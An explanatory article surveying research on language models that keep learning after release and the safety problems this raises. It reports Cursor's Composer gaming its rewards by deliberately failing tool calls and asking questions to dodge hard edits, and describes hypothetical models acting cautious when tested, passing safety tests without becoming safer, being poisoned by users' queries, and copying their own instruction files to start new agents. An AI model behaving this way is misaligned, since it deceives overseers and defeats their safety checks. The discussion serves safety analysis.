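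Companies can also reduce how much a model needs to learn. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said its most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. For example, a company might write down its procedures and separate the tasks that a well-briefed newcomer could do from those that depend on long experience. The model could then do useful work without learning what an employee picks up in six months on the job.

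## How close the labs are to models that update their own weights

While companies adapt to models that can't learn by writing down their procedures, several research groups are trying to build models whose weights keep changing during use. Google's researchers made the two best-known proposals, and other groups have since trained larger models on the models' own experience. In the most careful comparison so far, though, an agent improved much more when it kept its experience in context than when it was trained on it.

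### A small memory that keeps training

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), first posted on 31 December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a language model. The main part of the model attends only to a limited stretch of recent text. The memory network has to retain whatever is useful from earlier text, which it does by training as the model reads.

For each token, the model computes a key *k*, roughly what the information is about, and a value *v*, the information itself. The memory network *M* should produce the value when it receives the key, so its error is

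‖*M*(*k*) − *v*‖²

The program then computes the gradient *g* of this error, which shows how to change the memory's weights to reduce it. A large gradient means that the memory expected something else, and Behrouz and colleagues use it as a measure of surprise. Two equations update the memory:

*S*<sub>new</sub> = η*S*<sub>old</sub> − θ*g*

*M*<sub>new</sub> = (1 − α)*M*<sub>old</sub> + *S*<sub>new</sub>

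Here θ sets how much a new surprise changes the memory, η sets how much of earlier surprises carries over (the momentum), and α sets how much of the old memory fades. The model adjusts all three based on the text it is processing, so it can clear the memory when the subject changes.

Suppose the memory is a single weight, equal to 1, and it receives a key of 1 with a value of 5. The gradient is 2 × (1 − 5) × 1 = −8. With θ = 0.1, α = 0.1 and no earlier surprise, *S* is 0.8 and the weight becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.8 = 1.7. If the next token has the same key and a value of 1.7, the gradient is zero. But with η = 0.5, momentum still adds 0.4, and the weight becomes 0.9 × 1.7 + 0.4 = 1.93.

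Behrouz and colleagues included momentum because people tend to remember both a surprising event and what follows it. In this example, however, momentum only repeats part of the first correction and stores nothing about the second token, so the comparison with human memory is loose.

The layers that compute keys and values stay fixed during use. Training before release adjusts them so that the memory learns well later, much like the outer loop Amodei described in 2025.

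The models had 170 million to 760 million parameters. They could find information in texts of more than two million tokens and did better than standard models with the same attention window. But these tests measure how well a model uses a long text, not whether it improves at a job. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the system, found the results hard to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

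*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a model that continues its ordinary next-token training on the text a user gives it, without a separate memory for keys and values. Its developers train the model for this beforehand, so that its starting weights improve quickly on new text.

### Fast layers and slow layers

In November 2025 Google published a broader proposal, *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares a language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new ones. In a standard model, attention responds to every token, while the layers that hold most of the long-term knowledge never change after training. The paper proposes adding blocks of weights that update at various speeds between these two extremes.

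If three blocks update every 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens respectively, an 8,000-token document will change the fastest 16 times, the middle one four times and the slowest once. If the fastest overwrites something important, a slower block may still have it and can help restore it.

The paper also distinguishes two kinds of consolidation in the brain. One happens during or soon after an experience, while the person is awake, and the other involves replay during sleep. Behrouz and colleagues worked only on the first. Hassabis has emphasised the second, so even if their work fully succeeded, it would leave out the process he thinks AI may need.

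Their model, HOPE, combines these blocks with a version of the Titans memory that can also change how it computes its own keys and values. They trained it from scratch at two sizes, 760 million parameters on 30 billion tokens and 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion. The larger one averaged 58.0 percent on a set of common-sense and language tests, against 56.8 for Titans and 53.4 for a standard transformer. But HOPE was worse than the transformer at recalling exact details from a text, a serious weakness in an assistant that has to remember what a client said. On one such test, HOPE scored 41.9 percent and the transformer 67.3.

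None of those tests required the model to learn one thing after another. To test this, Behrouz and colleagues modified existing Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters so that their layers updated at different speeds, then trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The modified models did better than the usual methods at learning to sort customer queries and encyclopedia entries into categories introduced a few at a time.

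One test used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that the models could barely translate beforehand. Each model received material on one language and then the other before translating from both into English. An ordinary model relying on its context did well when given either language alone, but when given both, it did little better than it had with pre-training alone. The version of HOPE with three extra levels of memory received both languages and nearly matched the ordinary model's results on each language alone.

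Bing Liu, the textbook author, told Transformer that the idea was not new and that Google's researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less." Transformer added that the tests had not shown whether HOPE could acquire new skills in real-world settings. HOPE did learn a new skill, translating an unfamiliar language, but the researchers chose and ordered the material and told the model what to do with it. Liu's point is that a system with human-level learning would have to do all of this for itself. He also warned that when several learning systems run at once, it is hard to tell which one has made a mistake.

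The roboticist Chris Paxton thought HOPE was "far from use on anything more than toy tasks" because of its size. The Llama experiments weaken this objection a little, but 8 billion parameters is still far below the trillion or so that people estimate for Gemini 3 Pro.

Updating weights doesn't guarantee a lasting memory either. In one of the paper's designs, the faster blocks return to their starting values at the end of each context, so the model changes its weights throughout a conversation but starts the next one from the same place. Behrouz and colleagues write that forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network with limited capacity has to discard something to make room. When an investor asked Behrouz whether the work was enough for continual learning, he said it might be, "but I doubt that."

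### Teaching a model with its own better answers

Most work on larger models keeps the standard design and changes the training. The main danger with this approach is catastrophic forgetting. *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) warns that writing a particular text into a model's weights often makes the model worse at following instructions in general.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to reduce the damage. They use the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question and an expert's answer, while the student sees only the question and writes its own reply. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student learns to respond as it would if it had seen the expert's answer.

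Suppose the student gives the right next word a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.8. The method in effect rewards that word by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. If both give a word 0.5, the reward is ln 1 = 0. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model to copy the expert's wording even where its own was just as good. In one experiment, the fine-tuned model ended up almost twice as far from the original model as the teacher was, by a standard measure of the difference between probabilities.

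With the new method, a model with 7 billion parameters learned three skills in turn (answering chemistry questions, calling software tools and medical reasoning) and kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill deteriorated once training moved to the next. The new method did worse than fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion.

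Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training. It then answered 89 percent of questions fully correctly, compared with 80 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. A model that received the right article with each question scored 91 percent, though search is rarely that reliable in practice. For facts already written down, even this better way of changing the weights only roughly matched giving the model the right article.

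The method's bigger limitation for learning on the job is that it needs expert answers. Patel's editors learn mostly from his reactions, and he doesn't give them a perfect cut of every clip. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work and acknowledge that some forgetting remains. Training also takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

### Context against weights

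*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues) came much closer to testing learning on the job. The researchers, from Apple and the University of California San Diego, published it on 17 November 2026. They gave an agent, the 9-billion-parameter open model Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings: fixing one software project, organising files through one set of apps, measuring things in a simulated laboratory, and repairing queries to one financial database. The agent did the tasks in each setting in sequence, and the researchers scored each task before the agent could learn from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

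Some versions kept records of past attempts in the context window. Others trained a small set of extra weights with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. If four of 16 attempts succeed, and a success earns 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. Training reinforces each success by 0.75 and discourages each failure by 0.25. A third method, SDPO, resembles the one used by Shenfeld and colleagues. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), SDPO's teacher receives feedback such as error messages, while theirs receives expert answers.

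The table gives success rates in percent. The rows with context use the method of choosing records that worked best overall.

| What the agent kept | Software | Files | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weight changes (SDPO) | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Weight changes (GRPO) | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Records in context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
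| Records and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Records alone provided 20.6 of the 22.8 points that the best combination gained. This supports Amodei and Brockman's view that a system can learn a great deal with its weights fixed. Weight changes came out slightly ahead only on the database, which had 44 tasks, while the other settings had 21 or 22. Training may need a longer series of tasks to come out ahead, but one setting is too little evidence to be sure.

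The two methods also taught the agent different things. With records to read, it stopped looking up how the apps worked and exploring rooms it already knew about. But it also stopped checking its work, and on the database it increasingly submitted a repair without running any queries. Adding GRPO training restored much of the checking, and the agent still skipped the unnecessary exploration. So the records seem to have taught the agent about its surroundings, while the training seems to have improved its habits. If that holds for larger models, it would partly support Hassabis's wish for a model that changes, since much of what a good employee learns in six months is habit.

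The agent had favorable conditions, with at least 16 attempts at every task and a program to grade each one. A video editor gets one attempt and vague feedback. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a more realistic arrangement, in which software collects single attempts from an agent in use, trains on them in the background and loads the new weights into the running system. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that weight updates did better than learning in context when CLaaS was tested on an adversarial instruction-following task, so which method does better evidently depends on the task.

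In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), which appeared the same month, a team led by Jiajun Fan gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems. According to Faisal's *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (2026), the model found an internal pattern that distinguished the answers it finished from those where it ran out of tokens, then weakened that pattern by editing its weights directly, without training. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, or about 32 more correct answers.

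This model does update its own weights, but it fixed a general fault in how it worked, which its developers might have fixed before release. It didn't learn anything about a particular user or employer.

### A new version every five hours

At least one company, Cursor, already retrains a widely used model on its users' reactions several times a day. The model, Composer, is the one behind the AI agent in Cursor's code editor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post that Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026.

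Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version of its model and turns their reactions into rewards. For example, it can reward an edit that stays in the user's code and penalise one that provokes a complaint. It then updates all of the model's weights, tests whether the new version has got worse, and releases it if it hasn't. The cycle takes about five hours.

In a comparison with users, this training increased the share of edits that people kept by 2.28 percent, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent, and made replies 10.3 percent faster. These gains are small but useful for a product. If the figures are relative changes, users who sent 1,000 dissatisfied messages before would now send about 969. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many updates these gains took.

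The model also learned to exploit flaws in its rewards. At first Cursor threw away any example in which Composer had tried to use a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make such errors when it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Later, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written, it began asking users questions when it should have made difficult edits. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards, but a model learning on its own in one office would have nobody to do this.

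Cursor already updates its model more often than the labs do in Kokotajlo's scenario. But every customer gets the same weights, which reflect what worked for customers in general, so the model doesn't learn any one customer's job. If 70 percent of teams like short comments in their code and 30 percent like long ones, the rewards will favour short comments, and the model may get worse for the 30 percent with each release.

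Cursor also needs far more experience than an employee does. The employee in the earlier example took in 3.75 million tokens in six months, while Cursor uses several billion for a single update. It would take about 267 such employees to take in one billion tokens over the same six months.

Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations, which would be closer to what Patel asked for. But they describe the signal as noisy even with billions of tokens, and a small company would produce much less data.

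Learning stored in the weights also doesn't automatically pass to the next model. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same open model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Cursor started from Kimi K2.5 each time, anything one version learned from users could reach the next only through data Cursor had kept. Mowshowitz's question about what survives when a developer replaces the model therefore applies even more to learning stored in weights than to learning stored in notes.

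### What hiring and new companies can show

People who follow the labs also look for clues in whom they hire and who leaves. A job posting for a continual learning researcher would show that a lab was spending money on the problem. It would be weak evidence of progress, because the lab would need more staff whether or not it had a promising method.

A lab's advertisement for continual learning researchers is weak evidence that it has a working method. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance a lab has one, and that the chance it advertises is 80 percent if it does and 70 percent if it doesn't. Seeing the advertisement then raises the probability of a working method only from 20 percent to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.56), or about 22 percent. Amodei has said outright that Anthropic is working on continual learning, so we would learn almost nothing new from an advertisement there.

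Published papers are better evidence, because they show what a team tried and how well it worked. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni wrote both Google proposals, with one more co-author on the second, so a small group has pursued the same line of research since at least 2024. But a company has less reason to publish a method once it becomes valuable. If Google stopped publishing on the subject, the work might have failed or it might have gone into Gemini.

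New companies such as Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence and Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab show that experienced researchers and their funders consider the problem important and unsolved. But founders raising money for a new learning method benefit if investors believe that current methods will reach their limits, so their incentive is the opposite of Amodei's. Jeff Dean's departure from Google is harder to interpret. He reportedly wants a more plastic system, but that doesn't establish what his company is building.

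### Scoring the predictions

Whether anyone has solved continual learning depends on the test. A fair one goes back to the new hire with whom the public argument began. A released, general-purpose model would have to do one job for six months and meet four conditions:

1. By the end, it does the job clearly better than a copy of the same model with no experience of it.
2. It learns from the sort of feedback an employee gets.
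3. No engineer builds special training for the job.
4. It remains as good as before at other things.

A model can pass this test using only notes, as Brockman would want. Anyone who agrees with Hassabis can also require the model's own weights to change.

None of the systems in these studies passes even the easier version. The agent in the Apple study improved a great deal, but over at most 44 tasks, with repeated attempts and automatic grading. Shenfeld and colleagues relied on expert answers. Cursor's engineers monitor the rewards, and its model learns from all its users at once. The systems Asawa and colleagues tested relied on context and notes, and they also fall well short.

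| Prediction | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas, December 2025: solved "in a satisfying way" | End of 2026 | Not met by any of these systems |
| Patel, December 2025: labs will probably release something they call continual learning | End of 2026 | Not met by the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini |
| Amodei, February 2026: a good chance of a solution in one or two years | February 2027 to February 2028 | Not yet due |
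| Amodei, February 2026: an AI as good as an editor with six months' experience, in one to three years | Early 2027 to early 2029 | Not yet due |
| Kavukcuoglu, May 2026: "self-learning" might be happening in a year | May 2027 | Not yet due |
| Kokotajlo, 2025: a 50 percent chance of flexible online learning | End of 2028 | Not yet due |

Douglas's prediction looks wrong with less than four weeks to go. He could argue that programming agents with good notes are already satisfying, and many of their users might agree. But by that standard the prediction was close to true when he made it, since Claude Code already worked from written instructions and summaries in 2025. Anthropic could also have an unpublished method that would fulfill the prediction, in which case he was right about the research but outsiders can't yet know it.

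Research from 2026 is moderately encouraging for Amodei. In the Apple study, most of the improvement came from context, which fits his view of in-context learning. Training on experience added a further useful gain, which suggests that a lab could combine the two without waiting for a new kind of model. The feedback is the hardest part to carry over to ordinary jobs, because nearly all of these gains came from tasks with a correct answer that a program could check.

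## Whether models should keep learning after release

In his February 2026 interview with Ross Douthat, Amodei raised the possibility that AI developers should deliberately leave out continual learning. Douthat had asked whether millions of AI agents could lose their good values as they interacted, especially once they learned more continuously. Amodei replied that agents currently have fixed weights. He said plenty can go wrong because they encounter a huge variety of situations, but it is always the same agent, and its alignment (how well its goals match what people want from it) is "a constant thing." He said this had made safety easier, and that learning on the job "would introduce all these new alignment problems."

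He said that perhaps the way to make AI systems safe is "by not having them do continual learning." He linked the idea to international treaties that would close off one path of development and leave others open. He said he still had a lot of scepticism, but that this kind of agreement "at least doesn't seem dead on arrival."

Anthropic was meanwhile developing the ability. When Amodei told Patel so the same month, he did not bring up the safety objection.

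The two statements are compatible, because a company can work on something it would give up under a treaty that also bound its competitors. Giving up continual learning also looks like a small sacrifice to Amodei, who doubts that it is needed. It would look much larger to Hassabis. If AGI does require continual learning, a ban on continual learning would also be a ban on AGI, and governments would have far more reason to cheat.

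A treaty would also have to define what it prohibits. Cursor retrains its model on users' reactions every five hours but tests each version before releasing it, so a ban on learning after release might not cover this practice. A ban on changing the weights would not cover Amodei's suggestion of a longer context.

### How a safety test goes out of date

Before release, developers test whether a model will, for example, help someone write malware or build a weapon. The results apply to the weights they tested and may not hold if those weights later change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this problem with an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot, which passes its tests and then updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

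Over six months, CodeBot might learn a lot about breaking into computers from security researchers with legitimate reasons to discuss it. It might behave more cautiously when a conversation resembles a test, so that testers no longer see how it treats ordinary users. It might also stop refusing dangerous requests. Suppose 95 out of 100 users who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose. If CodeBot complies, all 100 are satisfied, including the five it should have refused. Training on satisfaction would reward it for complying every time, even if no one attacked it.

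Safety training is also vulnerable to catastrophic forgetting, because a model's refusals depend on the same weights as its other abilities. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote on evaluation and alignment, Chan (2026) cites evidence from ordinary fine-tuning. One study found that even harmless, commonly used training data can weaken a model's safety training. In another case, a researcher trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on a small collection of web text and turned it back into something like a raw text predictor. Both cases involved a single, deliberate round of training, so they show that the damage is possible but not how often it would happen to a model that learns gradually.

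Retesting a model after every update would be expensive. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company runs its own model and updates it every minute, which makes 720,000 new versions a day. If each safety test took an hour, 30,000 tests would have to be running at any moment. Chan adds that developers also can't keep repeating the reinforcement learning that aligns a model, because it is a massive and costly part of training.

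Copies of a model that kept learning would also become different from one another. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues write the probability of a reply *y* to a message *x* as *P*(*y* | *z*, *x*), where *z* is everything the system has kept from its past. A frozen system's *z* never changes, so one test covers every copy, but each copy of a learning system has its own *z*. A medical assistant that learns from many sympathetic conversations might get worse at reasoning about patients' privacy while a copy at another hospital does not, so testers would learn little about one by testing the other.

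### What Choi said at Davos

Transformer credited Yejin Choi with the warning that old safety tests might no longer be valid. In the transcript of the 20 January 2026 panel in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), the speaker is another panellist, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The transcript contains errors, but Choi's next words are a reply to the warning, so it probably came from Bengio.

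Choi thinks AI has to break the textbook rule against mixing training with testing, which she described as "almost a sin." A baby is in "deployment mode" from its first day, she said, and her own research is on models that learn while in use. When the moderator, Nicholas Thompson, asked whether billions of users teaching a model would create new problems, she answered "yes and no" and thought the danger was far off.

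The textbook rule still matters for safety. It exists because a model that has trained on its test questions can score well without having learned anything general. Chan worries about a similar effect in models that never stop learning. If developers keep running the same safety tests, the model can learn from them, and it may learn to pass them without becoming safer.

Choi replied to Bengio that a model should learn human norms and values from the start and build everything else on top of them. Bengio asked about reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not want. Choi said that people don't spend their lives pursuing a single reward, and that an AI should likewise weigh many values and leave unclear cases to humans. This answer describes the goal well but doesn't explain how to stop later training from changing those values.

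### Who benefits from the feedback

Users can also corrupt a model deliberately. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine an attacker who sends innocent-looking chemistry questions, each of which slightly changes what the model refuses. Patel asked, in an August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode on the era of continual learning, what would happen if a lab pooled what its model learned from different customers. One user might then plant a hidden instruction that affected everyone.

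Nathan Lambert objects to the companies' incentives, a concern that would remain even if nobody attacked the model and every update passed its tests. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he warned of "a rapid and personalized feedback loop back to some company-owned AI system". Transformer compared this with social media, where algorithms already adjust to each user in real time. An assistant that learned from whether people came back could become flattering or hard to stop using, even if its learning method worked as designed.

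Patel's predictions give some idea of those incentives. He expects that switching to another company's model would become like replacing an experienced employee with an untrained intern, which would let the labs charge much more. He also predicts that labs might offer discounts to customers who let them train on their work, and withhold the best models from customers who refuse.

Patel also expects pressure to release models sooner. Anthropic had reportedly used its Mythos model internally since February before releasing it to the public in June. Patel thinks a company could not hold a model back for four months if a rival's weaker model was improving through use in the meantime. If he is right, continual learning would make pre-release tests less informative and leave less time for them.

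### Staged updates, limits and rollback

The simplest reply is to let a model learn but release what it has learned in stages. Rohan Subramani, Rauno Arike and five co-authors expect something like this in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of posts on AI safety. In the post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, they suggest that companies might keep the agents that learn most freely mostly in-house and release snapshots as often as they could test them thoroughly.

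As a rough calculation, suppose each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging some safety behaviour. A model updated every five hours goes through about 1,750 updates a year, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁷⁵⁰, or about 83 percent. If tests catch nine in ten failures before release, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 16 percent. This assumes that the tests stay equally good, which Chan doubts. Staging also gives up part of the benefit of continual learning, because a snapshot shared by all customers can't learn one customer's job.

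Rollback limits the damage from bad updates that safeguards miss. If a company discovers in June that its model picked up a bad habit in March, it can restore the version from February. But it also loses the useful things the model has learned since then, and the more a customer values that learning, the more tempted the company will be not to roll back.

Developers could also limit how much a model may change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a new test once a model has changed by a set amount from the version that passed. That amount is hard to choose, because a model that changes its answer to one request in 10,000 has hardly changed on average, but that request might be for help with a weapon. The initiative also proposes keeping safety behaviour in a separate part of the model that does not learn, and checking after each update that the internal features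 behind the model's refusals are still there. Researchers don't yet have mature tools for such checks.

Chan would like models to have firm core values and more flexible beliefs about everything else, an idea taken from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is about one possible way to make updates more selective. If a model can infer its current task from context, training might change only the weights relevant to that task.

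Some tests may also remain useful for longer than others as the world changes. Chan gave the example of a self-driving car, which should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night. Testers can check this even after the laws change, because they only have to compare the car's behaviour in the two conditions. Nobody had yet applied the method to continual learning, and Chan thought it would probably not be enough by itself.

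Patel would prefer regulators to inspect models monthly or quarterly instead of once before release. He worries that governments will lock in rules designed for models that don't change. Regular inspections make sense, but a model that changed every day would go through about 90 versions between quarterly inspections, so inspectors would need some way to know when to inspect early. A check before release would still be useful, since that is when a new model first reaches millions of people.

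Fixed weights also pose a safety risk, because they preserve a model's faults. When a model misbehaves in a situation its developers did not foresee, they usually change its written instructions and wait for the next version to fix the cause. Subramani and colleagues point out that a model might be corrected much sooner, and perhaps more reliably, if it could learn from the incident. They caution that a method that works well for teaching skills may work less well for teaching values.

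### Risks that stored notes already raise

Amodei's claim that alignment stays constant is true of the weights but only partly true of behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues count text in the context window and stored notes, as well as weight changes, as forms of continual learning. They cite evidence that long conversations can already make a model less likely to refuse requests. They consider it plausible that notes will have similar effects, since notes carry over between conversations.

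Notes also make tests harder to design. An agent that has worked somewhere for six months has a memory full of connected events, such as a decision that led to a complaint, which led to a new habit. Subramani and colleagues think testers could invent a memory of the same length but would struggle to reproduce these connections.

Shared notes can spread a bad idea between agents, as may happen when several copies of Claude Code work from the same instruction file. Text is riskier than weights in one respect, because an agent could copy the files that define its behaviour and start another agent with them, which is much easier than stealing a model's weights.

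People can read and delete a model's notes, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful lesson from its weights. This is why Subramani and colleagues worry most about changes that are both unlimited and unreadable, and generally favour learning through text. Deleting notes is not always dependable, because ChatGPT's memory can keep many copies of a remark, but it is still far easier than repairing a model's weights.

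### A small survey of safety researchers

Subramani and colleagues also asked AI safety researchers what they expected. Ten replied, and the published results cover nine, including people from METR and Redwood Research. Every question was optional. The survey defined an effective continual learner as an agent that makes lasting updates while in use, learns new abilities efficiently from them, and does not catastrophically forget old ones.

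| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Will continual learning agents be widespread within three years? | 5 of 7 gave it less than a 50% chance, and 3 of those less than 30% |
| Will the first transformative AI systems be continual learners? | 4 of 6 gave it more than a 50% chance, and 3 of those more than 70% |
| Will continual learning agents based on language models reflect on their goals? | 8 of 9 expected this |
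| Will reflection significantly change the goals of early transformative ones? | 3 of 7 expected this |

"Transformative" here meant able to do the work of most full-time jobs, or work that earns more than half of all wages. The last two questions concern a risk that depends on memory. An agent told to be both helpful and honest may find that these goals conflict and decide that one matters more. An agent without memory would lose that conclusion when the conversation ends, but a continual learner could keep it and act on it from then on.

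So few people responded that one different answer would move a result by 11 to 17 percentage points, and the researchers called the survey fairly low-effort. It is more useful as a record of disagreement. Answers to each of the three forecasting questions ranged over 70 percentage points, and only three of the 18 numerical questions had every answer on the same side of the midpoint. On one of those three, everyone thought continual learning would give attackers more ways to corrupt a model through training.

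The comments varied as much as the numbers. One respondent thought labs had held back on continual learning because they can't know what users will write, and so can't control what a model would become. Another suspected that continual learning was much closer than the series assumed, since AI agents already working in the labs might share a great deal through codebases and skill files.
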